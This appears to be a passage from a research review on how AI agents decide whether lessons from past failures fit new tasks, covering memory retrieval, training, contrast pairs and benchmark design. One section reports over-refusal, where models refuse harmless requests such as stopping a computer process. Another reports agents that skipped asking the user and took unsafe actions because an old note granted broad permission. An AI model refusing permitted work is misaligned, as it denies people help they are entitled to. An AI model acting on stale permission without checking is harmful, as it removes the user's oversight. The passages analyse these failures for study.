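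Checks outside the model provide new facts. When Tang and colleagues replaced their automatic tests of lessons with a language model's judgment, success on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 36.7%. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gives the model that maintains an agent's memories read-only tools to look for counterexamples and missing preconditions. The shop's agent could likewise ask the storage service whether version history is on, and the answer wouldn't depend on the agent's confidence.

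AMV-Guard still can't check a fact unless the model identifies it as relevant. In tests with unfamiliar tools or loosely worded records, AMV-Guard found 92% to 96% of the critical facts, and 8% to 15% of cases ended in a harmful action.

If an action is reversible, the agent can try the lesson out. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), an agent can use a new lesson at once, but only provisionally. The system records the lesson's predicted effect before the agent acts, then compares it with what happened. The agent can't change the prediction to fit the result, and the lesson must be promoted before the agent can use it in later tasks.

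One of Qin and colleagues' agents did something similar without being told to. Its notes from earlier forecasting tasks suggested a daily pattern that repeated every 96 steps. The agent said it wouldn't assume this carried over, looked at the new data and found a pattern that repeated about every 288 steps. It kept the general method but changed the length of the cycle. Its first forecast had less than half the error of one by a copy of the agent with unrelated notes.

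The agent can also ask a person, who may know things that it can't look up, such as whether anyone still needs the old photos. Asking has downsides, as with the owner on her flight, so the agent should treat it like any other check. But an agent's own notes can stop it from asking. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, models recorded overly broad permissions, and the researchers give six examples in which a note from a minor chore affected a high-stakes task. Without the note, the agent never took the unsafe action in ten runs of each task, because it asked the user, pointed out the risk or ran a check that revealed the problem. With the note, it took the unsafe action in all ten runs of each task, as its first or second step. If a note tells an agent to stop asking, the agent should therefore follow it only in jobs where a mistake would do no more harm than in the original one.

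## Can a model be trained to judge whether a lesson applies?

Replays, votes and outside checks don't change the model's own judgment. Training can change either the component that picks which memories to show, as in Memento, or the model that reads them and acts.

### Learning which memories to show

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards, but they apply it to the memory store and leave the language model alone. Each memory carries a number Q, an estimate of how well tasks go when the agent uses that memory. For a new task, the system first finds memories whose original requests had similar embeddings. It then ranks them by a score that, in the best-performing version, gives similarity and Q equal weight. After the task, it updates every memory that the model saw, using the reward r:

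Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

If α is 0.1, a memory at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success (r = 1) and falls to 0.45 after a failure (r = 0).

The researchers then froze the store and tested the agent on new tasks from four sets, covering coding, operating systems, databases and household chores. The agent completed 79.4% of them on average, compared with 76.5% when it used plain similarity search and 70.9% when it had no memory.

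The weakness of this method is that each memory has only one Q, whatever the task. Zhang and colleagues show that Q settles around an average:

Q(m) → Σ_s E[r | s, m] · P(s | m).

Here s is a situation in which the system retrieves memory m, E[r | s, m] is the expected reward for using m there, and P(s | m) is that situation's share of all the times the system retrieves m. Suppose the shop's agent has two lessons about migrations, "back up first" and "skip the preparations". On the test database, backing up often makes the agent miss its time limit. With invented rewards:

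| | Live database | Test database | Q if 30% of jobs are live | Q if 70% of jobs are live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Back up first** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| **Skip the preparations** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The agent ranks "skip the preparations" first for both databases when most jobs use the test database, and ranks the backup first for both when most jobs are live. No pair of Q values gives the right order for both databases. Similarity can't fix this, because the two requests sound almost the same.

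As with Memento, a high Q doesn't show that the memory helped. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures a memory's contribution directly by restarting the agent from the same point with and without the memory and comparing the rewards. The memories are facts and events from earlier in the same long task, such as an action that failed. In 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons on household chores, the memory made no difference. The average gain was 0.176 after a failure and 0.029 otherwise, and the gain had almost no correlation with how relevant the memory looked.

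A small statistical model was then trained to predict how much a memory would help, using factors such as its age, the agent's progress and the memories already chosen. The same memory can therefore score high in one situation and low in another. With room for only 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.6% of 134 chores, compared with 65.7% using keyword search and 82.8% using the best rival method, which completed five fewer chores. The predictions were rough, with a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the measured gains.

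Counting memories that help on one task and hurt on another can suggest that fit matters even when it doesn't. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated memories whose effect was a fixed amount for the memory plus a fixed amount for the task, so fit played no part. Between 53.5% and 92.0% of the memories still helped on some tasks and hurt on others, because some tasks went better with any memory and others went worse.

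A fairer test compares each memory's effect on two groups of questions. Yang and colleagues did this using records of web pages that an agent had visited. A memory raised accuracy by 33 percentage points more on questions whose answer it contained than on matched questions. This is good evidence that how well a memory fits the question matters for recalling facts. In their trials on software and scientific coding, memories had no measurable effect.

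A lesson's value also depends on what else the model sees, since a second note about backups may add nothing to the first. *UpliftMem* (2026) therefore learns how much a whole set of memories helps, compared with acting without it. *MemComposer* (2026) trains a component to choose which memories to show, how many and in what order. In *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026), a small trained model writes new guidance for each problem instead of retrieving old notes. None of these systems trains the model that acts, so it may still misuse a well-chosen lesson.

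### Training the model that uses them

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, fine-tuned small open models, which means training them further, on easier kinds of task. They then tested the models on harder kinds that the training had left out. The table shows success on the harder kinds for one model, Ministral 3-8B:

| Past episodes in the prompt | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
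|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| **Only during the test** | 67.2% | 28.1% |
| **During training and the test** | 88.5% | 42.2% |

The model seems to have learned how to use an example as well as how to do the chores. But the store held a scripted expert's attempts at the same kinds of task, so the experiment mostly tested whether the model could use a suitable example, not whether it could reject an unsuitable one. The results with failures were mixed. When the model had only the record of its own first attempt, it did better on a second attempt in ALFWorld, even though all 61 first attempts had failed. In ScienceWorld, using its own attempts made it do worse.

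In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to compare the situation a retrieved memory came from with the present one, then keep, revise or discard the memory before acting on it. The agent gets 10 points if the whole task succeeds and none if it fails, plus a small bonus for following the required format, so nobody labels the right choice for each memory.

The model trained with memories completed 85.2% of household chores, compared with 76.4% for a model that learned by reinforcement without them. It still completed 83.0% when the researchers switched its memories off, so most of the gain came from greater general skill rather than from judging memories during the test. With unrevised memories it completed 79.6%, which is worse than with none.

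### Lessons stored as weights

Self-Direction, the system in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, stores each lesson as a small set of extra weights called an adapter. (These adapters, not written notes, produced the 18.9% rate of avoiding an earlier mistake three times in a row.) It works as follows:

1. After learning that it has failed, the agent reflects on the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done.
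2. The system trains an adapter on those examples, leaving the original weights unchanged. Writing the examples and training take about eight minutes in total.
3. When the agent fails a later task, the system loads the adapter whose original task description is most similar, and the agent tries again.
4. If that attempt fails, the system removes the adapter and the agent makes one last attempt.

Some of these lessons transferred to other tasks. With 28 adapters from easy research questions in the GAIA benchmark, success on 86 harder questions rose from 40.7% to 51.2%. Allowing two attempts without any lesson gave 43%, so a single retry explains little of the gain, but Self-Direction could use up to three attempts. In another test, three adapters from office operations tasks raised success on 24 workflow tasks from 75.0% to 87.5%, a gain of three tasks, some of which ordinary retries might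 have solved.

The adapter is chosen by comparing task descriptions, so training doesn't teach this agent to judge whether a lesson applies. When the researchers deliberately loaded the least similar adapter, the agent recovered from 9.6% of its failures, compared with 27.7% for the full method, and did worse than if it had simply tried again. A model can ignore a written lesson after reading it, but it can't ignore an adapter that is already changing how it computes its answers.

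### Learning from contrast pairs

One way to find the limits of a memory is to keep it fixed and vary the task. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers its user is a cardiologist. That memory is a good reason to use technical language when explaining a new guideline, but not to prefer the user's favourite treatment when the patient's test results support another.

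In MemAdapter, a language model generates several kinds of hypothetical task in which a memory might come up and works out what the memory could justify in each. It then decides what role the memory should play in the actual task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and plain similarity search, this raised accuracy on MemSyco-Bench from 70.4% to 89.9%. Three rounds of ordinary reflection reached 84.2%, so the gain probably came partly from the hypothetical tasks and not just from extra reasoning. The method can also make a model rely too little on memories. With GPT-5.6-sol, accuracy on questions that called for personal details fell from 75.7% to 70.7%.

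MemAdapter works through prompts and trains nothing, and its memories are about users, not failures. But varying the task in this way could also produce training examples, in the form of contrast pairs. There are two useful kinds of pair:

- **Alike on the surface, different action:** a migration on the live database needs a backup, and one on the throwaway test database doesn't.
- **Different on the surface, same action:** a migration on the live database and a job that overwrites the only copy of the photos both need a backup.

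To see why both kinds help, let a be 1 if the request mentions a migration and 0 otherwise. Let b be 1 if the job would destroy the only copy of data that people need. Suppose a simple model follows the backup lesson when

ua + vb > ½,

and training sets the weights u and v. If the training examples are only a live migration (a = b = 1) and a spelling correction (a = b = 0), then u = 1, v = 0 fits them perfectly, and so does u = 0, v = 1. The first of these models has learned the word and the second has learned the danger. Adding the test database (a = 1, b = 0) forces u to be at most ½, so the word is no longer enough. Adding the photos (a = 0, b = 1) forces v above ½, so the danger is enough by itself.

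Contrast pairs rule out only the shortcuts that their author thought of. If every dangerous job in the training set also ran at night, the model could still learn to judge danger by the time of day. The quality of the pairs also depends on how accurately the original failure was diagnosed.

Language researchers have used this idea to test and train models. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test items slightly, usually changing the right answer. Models that had done well on the originals often did much worse on the edited versions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference*, had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. A classifier trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while one trained on both did well on both.

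Wu and colleagues tested their trained agent in a similar way. They had a strong language model make small edits to 1,000 situations so that the retrieved memory no longer applied. On household chores, the agent rejected the memory in 6.4% of the edited situations, up from 0.6% before the edits. It passed the memory on unchanged in 37.3% and revised it in the rest. On shopping tasks, it rejected 78.8% of memories after the edits, but it had already rejected 72.1% before them. The agent noticed some of the changes, but its judgment was crude. This isn't surprising, since a reward for the whole task gives little information about which memory to reject.

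Those edited situations served only as a test. None of the training methods above uses contrast pairs to teach an agent when a lesson from failure applies, so the case for doing so rests mainly on results from text classification.

### A safety lesson learned too broadly

Safety training also teaches models lessons, such as not helping someone to kill. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process, which means stopping a program, has learned to avoid the word "kill" rather than the harm. Researchers call refusing harmless requests like this over-refusal.

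XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse harmless requests, using 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its standard instructions. In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model refused less than 1% of harmless requests, though on a different set of requests.

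The unsafe prompts matter as much as the safe ones, because a model that never refused anything would have no over-refusal. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) shows that a few hundred safety examples made models much safer, but too many made them refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) taught OpenAI's reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. The models became harder to trick into giving harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. This fits the idea that a model judges better when it learns the reason behind a lesson.

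### Aligning a model with decided cases

Some researchers would guide a model's behaviour with a collection of decided cases as well as general rules. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose starting with questions people might ask an AI system, such as requests for legal advice. Experts identify the facts that matter in that field, a language model varies those facts to produce new cases, and members of the public judge what the system should do in each. The system can then treat the judgments as precedents. The variations could also supply contrast pairs, because two versions of a request might differ in a single fact and receive opposite judgments.

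Verdicts pose the same problem as lessons, because each verdict could have been reached for many reasons. If the public approves of an answer about a tenancy dispute, the model has to infer whether the approval depended on the country, the urgency or the user's access to a lawyer. Asking people for their reasons would help, but people who agree on a verdict may have different reasons for it.

The experts who choose which facts to vary also have a lot of influence, since the public never judges distinctions the experts leave out. And a user can describe a harmful request so that it resembles an approved case. This can also defeat general rules, but a model that matches cases by their wording would be especially easy to fool.

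## How can this judgment be tested?

Comparing an agent's average score with and without its lessons may not show how well it judges when they apply, because gains on jobs where a lesson fits can hide losses on jobs where it doesn't.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, tested a series of memory systems on 71 scenarios, in which an agent receives corrections while working on one company and then works on another. Simple retrieval of old records scored 55% on average, and two more elaborate systems scored 70% and 82%. One scenario tests for negative transfer. The agent scored 100% on it without memory, 40% with simple retrieval, and 0% with both of the better systems. This hardly affected the averages, because the agent could fully pass only seven of the 71 scenarios without memory. A system that ruined all seven would lose about ten points. (Vahdat and Vaezipoor's final design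 scored 95% and passed this scenario too.)

An agent can also score well without judging anything. If lessons apply in 90% of the test jobs, an agent that follows every lesson will be right 90% of the time.

### Four cells, scored separately

The four cases from the shop make a better test. The agent should make a copy before it changes the billing database or the photos, but not before it refreshes the test database or corrects the spelling mistake. Three crude policies then give different patterns of errors:

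| Policy | Billing database | Test database | Photos | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always follow the lesson** | Right | False analogy | Right | False analogy |
| **Never follow it** | Missed analogy | Right | Missed analogy | Right |
| **Follow it if the wording is similar** | Right | False analogy | Missed analogy | Right |

Each policy gets two out of four, so the total can't tell them apart, but the separate cells can.

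A real test needs many cases in each cell, and the cases should be as alike as possible except for the fact that decides whether the lesson applies. *AgentAbstain* (2026) builds its tasks in pairs that use the same tools and type of environment. A single change to the request, the data or the tools turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should decline. For the shop, the designer could keep the migration the same and change only whether a script can rebuild the data. The test should score whether the agent made a usable copy before its first destructive command, since an agent can discuss a lesson sensibly and then ignore it.

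### What each control isolates

An agent might back up the billing database out of habit even without the lesson, so the test needs a run with no memory. That run also helps separate errors a memory caused from errors the agent would have made anyway.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on tasks that required facts from earlier sessions, such as an agreed refund. A program checked that each fact was missing from the later task and from the starting data, and agents without memory scored 0%. But in early runs, some agents paid the refund in the earlier session, as soon as they heard the amount, which made the later session look like a success. Mishra and Mishra fixed this by counting only successes that happened during the session being scored.

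The next control is an irrelevant note of the same length, because any extra text can change what a model does. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, gave a small model a neutral note telling it to handle each request with the functions available. Its success on new tool-use tasks rose by 4.5 percentage points, more than with either set of learned lessons. The comparison was exploratory, but without it, a similar gain from a lesson could easily have been mistaken for learning. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, compared the effects of related, unrelated, shuffled and no experience in Minecraft, and found no stable benefit from related experience.

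The last control puts the right lesson directly in view, as InMind did with its facts. With two further conditions, the test can separate all four places where the judgment can fail:

| What the agent gets | What the result isolates |
|---|---|
| **No memory** | None of the four: it shows what the agent does without a lesson |
| **An irrelevant note** | If the agent acts on its content, it has misjudged the fit |
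| **Its own lesson, placed in view** | If this works but searching didn't, retrieval failed |
| **A correct lesson, placed in view** | If this works but its own lesson didn't, it drew the wrong lesson |
| **A correct lesson and the fact that it applies** | If only this works, it misjudged the fit; if it still fails, it probably can't adapt the lesson |

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts the first two failures together as retrieval failures, whether the memory lacks the necessary detail or the search missed a good memory.

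In the public reviews of *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer objected that the test might measure the weakness of standard search more than the management of memory. He, Wang and colleagues replied that a retrieval failure is a memory failure, because an agent can't use information it can't retrieve. That is a good reason to score the whole system, but search failures and memory management failures still need different repairs.

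A score also doesn't show that the agent used its memory. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for evidence that an agent saved, retrieved and updated the right information. Two agent frameworks gained the same 0.13 points from memory (on a scale from 0 to 1), but one scored 0.64 for this evidence and the other 0.57.

### Separating discrimination from willingness

Suppose a test has 100 cases where the lesson fits and 100 where it doesn't. Agent A follows the lesson in 80 of the fitting cases and 40 of the others. Agent B follows it in 60 of the fitting cases and 15 of the others. Agent A misses fewer cases where the lesson fits, but it follows the lesson more often where it doesn't fit.

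Signal detection theory separates how well an agent tells the two kinds of case apart from how readily it follows a lesson. The simplest version assumes that each case gives the agent an impression of fit, and that the agent follows the lesson when this impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions have a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of case, but a higher average when the lesson fits. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

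d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The hit rate, H, is the share of fitting cases in which the agent follows the lesson, and the false alarm rate, F, is the same share for cases that don't fit. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate, H** | 80% | 60% |
| **False alarm rate, F** | 40% | 15% |
| **z(H)** | 0.84 | 0.25 |
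| **z(F)** | −0.25 | −1.04 |
| **Sensitivity, d′** | 1.09 | 1.29 |

A catches more of the fitting cases but discriminates worse. If B lowered its threshold until its false alarm rate matched A's 40%, the model predicts that B would catch 85 of the fitting cases, compared with A's 80. But this test is too small to establish that B is better. The difference in d′ is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.28, and a difference of that size would need roughly 800 cases of each kind to reach two standard errors.

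The agent with the higher d′ can still be the worse choice, because the best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. For the shop's price change, waiting unnecessarily wasted 200 minutes and wrongly going ahead wasted 300. Over the 200 cases, A's errors would waste 20 × 300 + 40 × 200 = 14,000 minutes, and B's would waste 40 × 300 + 15 × 200 = 15,000. B does worse because its threshold is too high for these losses. With the best threshold, it would follow the lesson in about 83 of the fitting cases and 37 of the others, and its errors would waste about 12,500 minutes. For the backup, a missed analogy does 199 times as much harm as a false one, so both agents should nearly always make a copy and the difference in d′ hardly matters.

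A similarity threshold that works for a few memories can fail when there are many. In *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, Chen and Wang (2026) set a threshold so that a store of eight irrelevant memories produced a false alarm 5% of the time. With 2,048 memories, the same threshold produced false alarms 84% to 100% of the time. This increase is to be expected. If the memories are independent, a 5% risk from eight means about 0.64% from each, or an average of 13 false matches among 2,048. A test with a handful of lessons therefore reveals little about an agent with thousands.

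### Memories that leak into unrelated tasks

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models with a list of facts about the user in view. Their 500 questions are of three kinds:

- **Leakage (200):** a memory from one area of life is irrelevant to a question about another, such as a school experience and a medical question.
- **Sycophancy (200):** a stored belief or trait might make the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively.
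- **Useful memory (100):** a good answer depends on the memory.

The median failure rates were 53%, 98% and 16.5%. For the first two kinds, a model failed if any of three answers was bad. Comparing leakage with useful memory shows why a test needs both:

| Model | Leaked an irrelevant memory | Failed to use a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 17.5% | 55.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 18.0% | 2.0% |
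| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79.5% | 4.0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 4.0% | 23.0% |

Llama and Claude look equally good if only leakage is measured, but Llama also failed to use most of the useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between questions, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so most of it depended on the content of the memories.

Another test showed the model only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question. Raising the minimum cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6 cut leakage from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a useful memory rose from 20% to 97%. The stricter filter mostly made the system less likely to use any memory.

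The failure rates are higher than in ordinary use because the test cases came from a search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. Also, the memories are facts about users, not lessons from failures.

### How the order of experience changes later performance

Most tests give every agent its tasks in one fixed or random order. In a pilot study for *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four agents worked through the same 50 tasks in two orders. The agent with the highest average score in one order had the lowest in the other.

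The main test uses 120 coding tasks and 120 tool-use tasks. To find out which tasks help with which, Yang and colleagues had three models attempt each task with and without another task as an example. They called a pair helpful or harmful if at least two models agreed. They then built sequences around a single repeated task, called the probe:

1. The agent attempts the probe with an empty memory.
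2. It works through five tasks that should help, and attempts the probe again.
3. It works through 100 more tasks, and meets the probe again after every 6 to 12 of them. In one version 70% of these tasks are helpful, and in the other 70% are harmful.

The agent stores nothing from the probe itself. Yang and colleagues tested eight memory designs, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The table shows three of them on the coding tasks. The last two columns give the average change in the probe score after the second attempt, in percentage points:

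| | Average score, mostly helpful | Average score, mostly harmful | Probe, mostly helpful | Probe, mostly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 70.2% | 67.7% | – | – |
| **Plain similarity search** | 70.0% | 67.4% | −5.3 | −14.9 |
| **HippoRAG-v2** | 70.5% | 67.9% | +5.0 | −10.2 |
| **AutoSkill** | 73.9% | 71.0% | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Harmful experience lowered similarity search's score on the probe by about 15 points. Similarity search looks harmless if judged only by its average score, which was within 0.3 points of the score with no memory.

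Recent experience mattered most. In a shorter experiment, all eight designs did better on their next attempt at the probe after five helpful tasks. When five helpful tasks followed five harmful ones, seven of the eight recovered.

Yang and colleagues then added a step called Selective Experience Use. Before each task, a language model reads what the agent has retrieved and decides whether to keep it, ignore it or summarise the part that carries over. They tell the model that a memory with different wording or a different subject may still contain a useful method. They measured forgetting as the average drop below the second attempt, ignoring any rises. Forgetting fell in all 12 comparisons, which covered three designs, by up to 16.8 points.

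An agent that ignored all its memories would have little to forget, so less forgetting alone doesn't show good judgment. Later attempts at the probe also improved relative to the first in ten of the 12 comparisons, which is more encouraging. But AutoSkill, the best design on the coding tasks, lost 2.2 and 3.3 points of average score there. The test measures results, so it doesn't show whether each decision to keep, ignore or summarise was correct.

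### Who decides whether a lesson applies?

All these tests require a known correct answer. One way to get one is to construct the environment, so that the designer knows why the first failure happened and whether the same cause is present in the new case. But a constructed case can be too simple. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents working in a whole company's files with agents working in small environments built around each task. Pass rates were higher in the small environments for seven of eight tasks. Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both settings (82.7% and 84.2%), so the small environments helped mainly by making the evidence easier to find.

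The scoring can be wrong too. In a blind audit for Mitra and Saluja, two model-based reviewers judged that 146 of 240 items in an established tool-use test were defective, nearly always because the scorer would reject a correct response.

Published cases can also leak into a model's training data. A model that has seen the photo case may make a copy even without being given the lesson, which the no-memory run would reveal. A model that has seen the test-database case is harder to detect, because it skips the backup in both runs, as an agent with good judgment might. New versions of the case with the decisive fact reversed would help, because a memorised answer would then be wrong.

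Experts can label the cases instead, and a designer can measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead if most cases have the same label, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *WorkWorlds*, the automatic grader agreed with domain experts on 93.8% of sampled runs, with a kappa of 0.85. Mishra and Mishra had a person check whether agents had used a remembered fact, and the automatic label agreed 93% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.63. These figures imply chance agreement of about 59% and 81%, respectively. Neither study had experts judge whether a lesson applied, which is harder. Experts can also agree because they share a mistaken diagnosis, so they should record which fact would change their answer.

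The third source is replay with and without the lesson, which directly measures the lesson's effect but not whether it fits the situation. In a preliminary test by Ning and colleagues, memories that were accurate and relevant still lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3% on questions drawn from tests of memory misuse. The effect can also depend on the model. In PATH-Bench, each model's verdicts matched the majority verdict for only 66% to 79% of the pairs that had one.

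Replay is also noisy. Mitra and Saluja cite a finding that 33% to 55% of task verdicts changed across four identical trials of customer service agents. In their own tool-use experiment, only one lesson passed the screening test, where it appeared to add 4.9 points. On new tool-use tasks, its estimated effect was −0.3 points. Rare disasters are even harder to test for. If a script destroys data once in a thousand runs, running it without a backup will usually look safe.

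These sources have different weaknesses, so disagreements between them are worth investigating. If the designer says that the photo job needs a copy, but the shop can recover the old photos without one in every replay, the storage service may be keeping old versions that the designer didn't know about.
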